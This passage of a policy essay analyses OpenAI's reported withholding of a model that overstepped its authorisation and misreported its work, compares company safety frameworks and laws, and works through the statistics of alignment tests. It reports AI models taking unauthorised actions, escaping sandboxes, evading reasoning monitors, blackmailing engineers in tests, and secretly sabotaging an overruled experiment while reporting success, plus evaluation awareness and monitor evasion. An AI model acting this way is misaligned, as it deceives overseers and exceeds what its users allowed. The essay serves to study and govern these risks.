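Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives OpenAI's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users about the work it had done. The tests therefore covered at least two kinds of conduct. For example, a model might use an account that the user had not authorised, or leave a failed step out of its report. The two together are worse than either alone, because a user who receives a false report is less likely to notice the unauthorised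 step.

OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra failed, how many tasks it attempted, which tools it had or whether the safeguards were on. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it was worse than GPT-6 Astra or just did not improve as much as OpenAI wanted. A company has less reason to publish a system card for a model it withholds, but other developers could learn a lot from the results that stopped a release.

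It is also unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model with tools. OpenAI's quoted explanation is about the release, and Bloomberg does not mention internal use. In late September, OpenAI had paused tool use for its most capable models, probably including GPT-6.1 Astra. After work resumed in October, the company could have used the model internally under the controls for Astra models, retrained it or stopped using it. If staff did use it, customers were protected but the model was still running close to OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic had found Mythos Preview's worst behaviour when using that model internally.

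OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have applied only to that model. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, lists an addendum for another model in the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### The model that replaced it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Nobody has published a retest of the shelved model, so readers cannot measure how much its replacement improved on it.

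Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this problem, which it calls "blocker deception". GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

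OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, one of which was that the model communicated poorly about its work. OpenAI then released a model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a closely related measure, so it does not require a new model to be at least as honest as the one it replaces on every test. The release may still have been the right decision, since the new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

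Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder, so he considers similar scores a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. That is a fair reason for caution about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it does not show that the model behaves worse in use. The concern about its increased ability to evade monitoring is more directly relevant to tool access than any reassurance from a similar average score.

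AISI tested both released Astra models again, this time for capability and without internet access. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. Sol never succeeded. Because of a configuration error, the models started further inside the network than AISI intended.

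The test also ran without the cyber safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded to this December result by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. The same reply would apply to AISI's September test, but it does not show how often the released model would overstep its task with those safeguards on.

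### Why OpenAI withheld only one

OpenAI has not explained why it released one model with limits and withheld the other. Its stated reasons suggest part of the answer, but the rest is inferred from the published results and the dates.

OpenAI could block users from creating exploits with GPT-6 Astra while letting them edit spreadsheets or repair ordinary code. It could not so easily separate the tasks in which GPT-6.1 Astra might exceed its authority, because almost any task with tools offers some opportunity to do so. This difference may explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits on a dangerous capability but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over a troublesome propensity.

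The severity of a single failure does not explain well why one model was released and the other withheld. Deceiving a software maintainer into accepting malicious code is worse than most unauthorised steps in an office. But frequency matters too. Suppose customers set a model 1,000 cyber tasks like AISI's, it attempts an attack in 29.2% of them, and safeguards stop 99% of the attempts. About three attacks would get through. If another model exceeded its authority in 0.1% of a million ordinary tasks, there would be 1,000 incidents. Under these assumptions, which are hypothetical apart from AISI's rate, the milder problem could justify the stricter response.

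OpenAI already had monitoring that could have covered GPT-6.1 Astra, so a lack of safeguards does not fully explain why it withheld the model. The decision is consistent with the company's earlier statement that monitoring cannot replace good alignment. Poor conduct would also have made the product worse even if the safeguards had caught every case, because a model that often oversteps would often set off the monitor, and customers would see more tasks paused or stopped.

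The timing probably made it harder to defend releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which had a known weakness in staying within its scope. GPT-6 Astra came out after OpenAI had strengthened its systems in August. By late September, another model had got round its internet restrictions, and Australia's prime minister had confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics. No public evidence shows that these incidents influenced the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and the test results could have been reason enough on their own.

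Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, an update, also did OpenAI less commercial harm than withholding GPT-6 Astra, a flagship, would have. Customers still had OpenAI's strongest released model, and they waited seven weeks for the next one. Without GPT-6 Astra, the company would have had no new flagship to compete with Anthropic's models. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so it also had a commercial reason to avoid a visible safety failure.

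OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra for conversation only, or with read-only tools, instead of withholding it. That would have removed most of the danger from the model exceeding its authority. It would have done less about misleading reports, and customers would have gained little from an update with less access to tools than GPT-6 Astra had.

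## What company policies and laws require

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct, but it had published no rule on how much misconduct would stop a release. Other written rules leave similar gaps. They differ on whether they cover misconduct in tests or only dangerous abilities, whether a developer must reassess a model before connecting it to a new tool, and whether their requirements apply before staff use the model or only before the public does.

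The norm of testing before deployment owes much to *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. They proposed testing both what harm a model could do and whether it was inclined to do it, and using the results in decisions about training and release. As a rule of thumb, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. A developer who follows this rule can take precautions without knowing the model's inclinations. But the rule gives little guidance on a less capable model that has already misbehaved.

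### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, the day before it released o3, and this still appears to be the latest public version. If a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must have them during development.

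OpenAI designed the framework for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A false report of a repair falls far below that level, as did the actual damage at Hugging Face. The framework's thresholds do not cover these lesser harms, which OpenAI says its other safety work addresses.

A model may need another review when it gets new tools. OpenAI applies the framework to "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" if earlier reports no longer fit the new conditions, and gives significant new features as an example. Some thresholds also refer to tools. For example, a model is at the Critical level in biology if it could make a regulated or novel biological threat without human help once connected to tools and equipment.

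However, the review applies only if the change could plausibly take the model over a threshold that OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. Tools that make a model better at biology would qualify for review, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in that field. Access to a company's refund system probably would not qualify, even for a model that often claims to have paid refunds when it hasn't.

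The framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI systems can do. OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. These clauses suit a coding agent that the whole staff uses, but they are a poor fit for the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was evaluating that model and may not have regarded this as deployment.

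### When misconduct counts under the framework

Under OpenAI's framework, misconduct has consequences mainly after a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI also studies research categories that it does not treat as thresholds. Two of these, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover "ability and propensity". If a model that has reached the High or Critical threshold is inclined to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must hold up despite that. The framework sets no consequence for the same inclination in a model below High.

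To argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm, OpenAI can rely on one or more of five claims:

- The model cannot carry out the harm by itself.
- It consistently applies human values, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It consistently follows instructions that rule the harm out.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop the harmful action.
- The system around the model leaves it no way to take that action.

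OpenAI gives trying to escape a container and lying to a user as examples of evidence against the claim about instructions. For the last claim, its possible safeguards include limits on internet access, other tools and credentials. If a model at the High level in cybersecurity repeatedly broke out of its sandbox in tests, OpenAI could no longer rely on the model's obedience and would need better oversight or tighter limits on tools. It is sensible for misconduct to affect access in this way, but OpenAI does not state how much disobedience would be enough to reject the claim about instructions.

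The framework also describes "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past deliberately weakened versions of its security controls. Such a test could have helped OpenAI before it relied on a sandbox that had held earlier models partly because they stopped trying to get out.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to internal deployment but objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. It also objected that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against misalignment. That is true of the main thresholds, but elsewhere OpenAI lists a misalignment report as a potential response to High capability in any of the three areas, so the gap is somewhat smaller than the commentary suggests. The lack of a required level of assurance is a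 more serious fault, because OpenAI could accept very different amounts of misconduct without breaking the rule.

OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk did not meaningfully rise.

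### Astra and the unfinished revision

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported 11 days later that the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

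OpenAI paused much of the work on Astra and required its strictest security for the rest. But it described these requirements in blog posts, and acknowledged that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It is debatable whether blog posts met the framework's condition for resuming development, because the framework does not specify what form the new standards must take.

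The practice OpenAI describes is now stricter than its published framework. In November, OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on sandboxing during research, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access. According to IThome's Chinese summary of the post, staff may then let a model reach systems including the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model's conduct should therefore matter most when staff start using it.

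In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* described tests of whether agents exceed their permissions, expose sensitive data or attack systems outside their task. OpenAI also tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. A model's behaviour can therefore affect these decisions even without a High capability score. But OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post without the approval needed to change the framework, and readers do not know what result would lead it to stop a run or withhold a tool.

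### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February, and the policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The rewrite centred on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk ["across all our deployed models"]. The Mythos Preview report shows that such an assessment can cover both misconduct and internal use.

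Before the rewrite, Anthropic's policy required the company to identify the main risks from a model's misaligned goals, and explain how it had reduced them, once the model crossed a certain capability threshold for AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but found it increasingly hard to be confident about such judgements. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had committed to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a good decision, because it meant the company examined the model's conduct despite being uncertain about its capability.

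In May, Anthropic also refined how it updates its assessments of individual models between scheduled reports. It could use these updates when a new tool changes a model's risk, although its summary of the revision does not mention tools.

The rewrite also made the policy less binding. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a staff member who led the change wrote that earlier versions had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that Anthropic would pause unilaterally under some conditions, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though that is much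 weaker than a duty to pause.

Anthropic has given outsiders somewhat more influence in return. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to hold the company to its mission, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. The trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also emphasises capability. Under version 3, published in September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch if a model has reached a relevant "critical capability level". It extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Its approach to misalignment also depends largely on whether a model can reason well enough about its situation to undermine human control, so a model that clumsily oversteps its task would not reach that level.

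### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A safety case fits decisions about tools better than a single capability score. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries and tie the argument to "a given context", so it may no longer hold when the tools change. For example, a case for a coding agent might depend on the agent having no network connection. If staff later connect it to the internet, they need a new argument, even though the model is the same.

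On 28 September 2026, three days after reporting that a model in training had reached the internet, OpenAI proposed applying this method much earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, so the evidence would include a model's past conduct.

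OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that by November, research jobs with agents needed an approved case. However, OpenAI itself approves the cases for the jobs it wants to run.

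Outside evaluators could reduce this conflict of interest. In September, Altman promised them employee-level access, matching a pledge by Anthropic, but OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. METR will study misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

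Mowshowitz objected in particular that the evaluators will not have access to OpenAI's Slack or check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher who saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's promise.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a second assessment in early 2027, which may be the most relevant to tool access because it would include information on how test results influence release decisions. If Transluce can publish what it learns, outsiders might finally see how a bad conduct result affects a release. These arrangements don't give any evaluator the power to refuse a release. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments also support its commitments under the voluntary White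 House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### The European code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about conduct and tools than the company frameworks. Companies that sign it must consider a model's propensities, such as misalignment with human intentions, disregard for the law and resistance to changes in its goals, as possible sources of large-scale risk. The chapter lists access to tools separately, as one of the model's affordances.

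A company that signs the code agrees to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges these risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to act, for example by restricting the release or withdrawing the model. A model's tendency to exceed its authority could therefore count against it, but each company proposes its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

The code also lists additional tools as an example of a change that can require a new model report, in which the company describes a model's risks and safeguards to the EU's AI Office. The change has to be serious enough to undermine the earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market. Between full assessments, the company also runs lighter tests at times it chooses, which may include when the model's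 tools change.

The code is much weaker on internal use. Companies have to assess risks during development, but they only have to finish the full assessment before the model goes on the market. The EU's AI Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the European market, so it is doubtful how far the Act applies to a research model that its developer uses only internally.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance.

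### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round its oversight. They must review their assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks.

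The law mostly lets developers decide how to test a model and what results are acceptable. It requires them to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Adding a tool does not necessarily count as a substantial modification, so a developer might do so without publishing a new report.

The law's rules on incidents address a model's behaviour more directly. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The rule excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Anthropic would therefore not have to report Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test set at a fictional company under this rule, but it might have to report similar deception against its real monitoring. The exclusion is reasonable for an incident rule, because developers would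 otherwise have an incentive not to look for deception. But it also means that a developer does not have to report a bad test result to the state before giving the model more access.

SB 53 can also make a company's own promises enforceable, since a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes under the law. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, for this purpose and to summarise how it follows the European code. The Preparedness Framework overlaps with that document, but OpenAI does not use it to meet the SB 53 requirement. It reserves the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

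The legal document's section on the risk that models get round oversight covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control are based largely on skill, and rise as a model becomes better at long tasks and at evading detection. A model that regularly and openly exceeded its permissions could therefore stay in the lowest tier if it remained less capable than human experts. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

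Two provisions could still help with decisions about tools. For models subject to EU law, OpenAI will update its report if new uses or integrations into its systems raise the risk enough to undermine the earlier judgement. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For example, OpenAI could record that it accepted a risk on the assumption that the model had no access to payment accounts. Any proposal to grant that access would then clearly require a new assessment.

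As amended, New York's RAISE Act broadly follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it does not yet impose this duty.

California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A company may therefore have to defend its models' behaviour in court even if it followed its own capability thresholds.

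### Why the rules rely on capability

OpenAI wants national law to take the same approach as its framework. Lehane (2026), writing on the company's behalf in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation. One good reason to base regulation on capability is that a tester can check whether a model broke into a target system, and a developer that has seen it do so cannot easily deny that it can. Capability results also indicate what an attacker could do with the model, regardless of how it tends to behave with honest users.

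Rates of misconduct are easier to dispute because they depend heavily on the setting. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, stating the limits explicitly eliminated nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks. A law that set a maximum rate would have to specify the test's instructions, tools and safeguards, and developers could then train their models to behave well in that test.

Precise rules are also easier to enforce. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It could identify such a small breach because the rule gave a number to check against, which a standard like "sufficiently aligned" does not.

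Capability is also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold required more subjective judgment than it would like. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it cannot prove otherwise. Both companies already make important decisions on uncertain evidence about capability, so uncertain evidence about conduct is, by itself, a poor reason to leave conduct out of the rules.

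A model does not cross a capability threshold by exceeding its authorised scope, just as o3 did not cross one by cheating. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra were equally capable, no capability threshold could explain why OpenAI released one and withheld the other. The rules need capability thresholds for the worst a model could do, and separate conditions that its conduct must meet before it gets particular tools. For example, a developer could require a person to approve every payment until the model had passed a specified test of unauthorised transactions.

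| Text | Does conduct count? | Does a new tool require a new assessment? | Does the duty begin before internal use? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Mainly once a model is at High or Critical | If it could take the model over a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | For significant internal agents, and during development at Critical | Company policy, under revision |
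| OpenAI's newer internal procedures | Yes, but with no published limit | A safety review at each new stage, with no published rule for each tool | Yes, including research jobs with agents | Company practice |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, in its risk assessments | Possible through updates between scheduled reports | Its risk reporting has covered internal use | Company policy |
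| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Mainly through the ability to undermine control | Mainly if capability rises | For large-scale use of models with advanced AI research ability | Company policy |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a source of risk | Yes, if it materially undermines the earlier judgement | Partly, with the full assessment due before release | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind |
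| California's SB 53 | In reportable incidents, and in whatever the developer's framework covers | Only if it amounts to a substantial modification | Yes, for catastrophic risk and extensive internal use | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

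## How much weight a test result can bear

The policies and laws mostly leave developers to decide what a bad result means. A worked example with invented numbers shows what that decision involves.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has a harmful propensity, such as a tendency to steal credentials when a task becomes difficult. The developer's test flags 60% of models that have the propensity and 15% of models that do not. Out of 2,000 such models, 100 would have the propensity, and the test would flag 60 of them. It would also flag 285 of the other 1,900. Only 60 of the 345 flagged models, or about 17%, would therefore have the propensity. Of the 1,655 models the test did not flag, 40 would have it, or about 2.4%.

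An alarm more than triples the developer's estimate, but the model is still probably harmless. A clean result roughly halves the estimate.

Both results become less informative if models recognise the test. Suppose half of the harmful models that would have set off the alarm notice they are being tested and behave well, so detection falls from 60% to 30%. The chance that a model is harmful is then about 9.5% after an alarm and about 4.2% after a clean result. The developer's estimate before the test was 5%, so a clean result changes it very little.

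The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. With the original test, a developer that started at 1% would reach about 4% after an alarm, while one that started at 20% would reach 50%. Two developers can therefore interpret the same result correctly and still reach different conclusions.

### From a probability to a decision about tools

The developer also has to consider what it gains from the tool and what it could lose. Suppose letting the model run code with network access gains the developer 10 units but loses it 100 if the model is harmful. Running code in a sandbox gains 5 and loses 20 if the model is harmful. Monitoring the networked version lowers its benefit by 2 and prevents 80% of the loss. The table gives the expected value of each option, which is the benefit minus the product of the loss and the probability that the model is harmful. After an alarm, that probability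 is 0.174, so unmonitored network access is worth 10 − (100 × 0.174), or −7.4.

| When the developer decides | Chance that the model is harmful | Networked code | Networked code with a monitor | Sandboxed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| After an alarm | 17.4% | −7.4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| After a clean result | 2.4% | 7.6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| After an alarm, if awareness halves detection | 9.5% | 0.5 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
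| After a clean result, if awareness halves detection | 4.2% | 5.8 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Without a monitor, the developer should choose network access before the test and the sandbox after an alarm. The sandbox becomes the better choice once the chance of harm passes 6.25%. The developer doesn't need to believe the model is probably harmful to choose it, because the possible loss is much larger than the benefit.

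With the monitor, network access is the best option both before any test and after an alarm, so a developer with such a good monitor gains almost nothing from testing first. But the 80% of the loss that the monitor prevents is an estimate. If it prevented less than about 63%, the sandbox would be better after an alarm. A METR employee found ways past Anthropic's internal monitoring, so a developer should have someone attack its monitor before relying on a figure like this.

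Evaluation awareness matters most after a clean result. With the original test, the developer could then remove the monitor without lowering the value. If awareness has halved the test's detection rate, removing the monitor lowers the value from 7.2 to 5.8. A developer that does not know how often models recognise its test should keep the monitor even after a clean result.

A developer should not apply this arithmetic literally, because real propensities come in degrees and nobody can put a single number on the damage from a stolen credential. The example is more useful for working out whether people who argue about an alarm disagree about the model, the quality of the test or the size of the loss, since different evidence bears on each.

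### What a thousand clean runs rule out

Testers often report that a model never misbehaved in some number of runs. By statisticians' rule of three, a model with no failures in n independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand clean runs therefore allow a rate of up to about 0.3%.

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no failures in n runs, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a model fails with probability p in each run. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that fails in 0.3% of runs would complete 1,000 runs without failing about one time in 20.

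An agent that fails 0.3% of the time and handles 100,000 tasks a day would fail 300 times a day. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 runs without a failure. Even that many would have been too few to find the rarest misconduct that Anthropic later saw in Mythos Preview.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the model's future work. A thousand runs of one scenario provide much less evidence about other scenarios than about that one. If the developer adds a tool, the old upper limit no longer applies, because the model didn't have that tool in any of the runs.

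### The "Agentic Misalignment" study

In the worked example, harmful models set off the alarm four times as often as harmless ones, but in Anthropic's study "Agentic Misalignment", published in June 2025, almost every model set it off. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies, in scenarios similar to the one in which Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed an engineer. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed at a rate of 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta at 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 at 79%.

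The study's best-known figure is the 96% blackmail rate for Opus 4, which came from a text-only version of the test, according to The Decoder. The rate may be different when Opus 4 has a working email account.

Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, on how the team built the scenario. Lynch tried hundreds of prompts before Claude blackmailed anyone. The team then made the chief executive unreachable, had employees try and fail to persuade the manager responsible, and set an imminent deadline for replacing the model. Prompts written for an earlier Claude model worked unchanged on models from four other developers. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's was enough to produce harmful behaviour.

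These results are little help in deciding which model should get more access. If the false alarm rate in the worked example were 50% instead of 15%, an alarm would raise the developer's estimate only from 5% to 5.9%. Nearly all the models may have shared a dangerous propensity, or the scenario may have prompted blackmail by models that would be harmless elsewhere.

Lynch thought nobody had seen such blackmail in real use because agents had limited permissions. They could read emails but not send them, needed approval for their actions, or worked in sandboxes. If that is right, the absence of real incidents is not a reason to remove those limits.

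In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later looked for failures in more ordinary work. In one scenario, the model was a research agent at an AI company. It had objected to an experiment that would change another model's ability to report on itself, and the project leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced a file the experiment depended on with one full of zeros, so the job ran normally but had no effect. Gemini reported success, and it admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

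Gemini intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Nine other models each intervened openly in 5 to 13 of their 20 runs. Ten models never secretly sabotaged the experiment in 20 runs each, but their true rates could still be as high as about 14%. Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs but cannot rank models. They also developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may mean only that nobody had found a version that would trigger the behaviour in that model.

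### Whether models recognise a test, and whether it matters

Lynch also reported that when the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs it judged real and 6.5% of those it judged an evaluation. If recognising the test caused this difference, the worked example should have cut the detection rate by more than half.

But the researchers sorted these runs by what Claude concluded and did not control the conclusion. If Claude was already absorbed in the story, that could have caused both the blackmail and the belief that the story was real. The gap is consistent with awareness suppressing bad behaviour, but does not establish that it does.

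Models can recognise many tests. For *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark developed with the UK AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and agent sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured the chance that a model would give a higher "test" score to a randomly chosen test record than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

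Li and colleagues measured how well models can spot a test when told to look for one. A model at work may never consider the question, so they treat their scores as an upper limit. They did not study whether models would act differently when they recognised a test. The results also depended on the materials used. Questions that worked well on one model could perform near chance on another, and every model judged sessions written by one Claude model to be the most realistic.

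The evidence on changed behaviour is mixed:

- **Altering the model internally.** *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting its internal activity. In some cases, this made harmful actions more likely. Because Anthropic changed the awareness itself, this is better evidence of an effect than Lynch's comparison.
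- **Telling the model that the scenario is real.** *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried this in the blackmail scenario with a specially trained version of Alibaba's Qwen model. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without the statement, and in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 with it, depending on where in the prompt it appeared. But it had voiced suspicion in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, so there was little awareness to remove.
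- **Comparing many models.** *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, who looked for a gap in how readily models complied with requests depending on whether they took themselves to be under observation. Only five models had a gap above 1%.
- **Comparing runs of one model.** Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, more than any other model. It sabotaged the work secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion did not make it behave better.

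Awareness of being tested therefore seems to improve the behaviour of some models in some settings. It could also make others behave worse, since a model may be less restrained when its actions appear to have no real consequences. In the worked example, worse behaviour during testing would raise the number of false alarms instead of lowering the detection rate.

A model's written output is an imperfect guide to whether it recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) discusses evidence that training on information about evaluations can lead a model to act more safely without mentioning a test. A model may also mention a test without concluding that it is in one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that models often raised the possibility of a test, then carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as though it were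 real. A threat of replacement generally made a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 more suspicious, so the threat in the blackmail scenario may itself reveal that it is a test.

A developer can estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running the same scenario with more and fewer signs of a test and comparing the results. It can also train a model to have a known fault and see whether the test catches it. Anthropic's audit missed a fault of this kind, so a clean audit does not rule one out.

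Sometimes a test produces no usable evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model too often voiced awareness that it was being tested. A developer should treat that as a missing result and keep the limits on tool access that were in place before the test.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

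In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it when it has tools. They used five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote matching requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each model one version in plain chat and others with simulated tools, such as one for wire transfers. A program checked the tool calls against 20 forbidden actions.

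Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. Qwen3-14B had one of the highest refusal rates in chat, 75%, so a chat test would have made it look like one of the safest models in the group, but it had the largest gap between its behaviour in chat and with tools. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the versions of the requests used with tools named the tools the model should use.

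Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. In chat, harmful requests produce a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present, and a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call in all five. But when the researchers restored the pattern to its strength in chat, most models still made most of their unsafe calls. Where restoring it did help, it usually stopped the model from using any tool. The pattern could therefore help a monitor decide which calls to examine, but developers cannot rely on restoring it to prevent unsafe calls.

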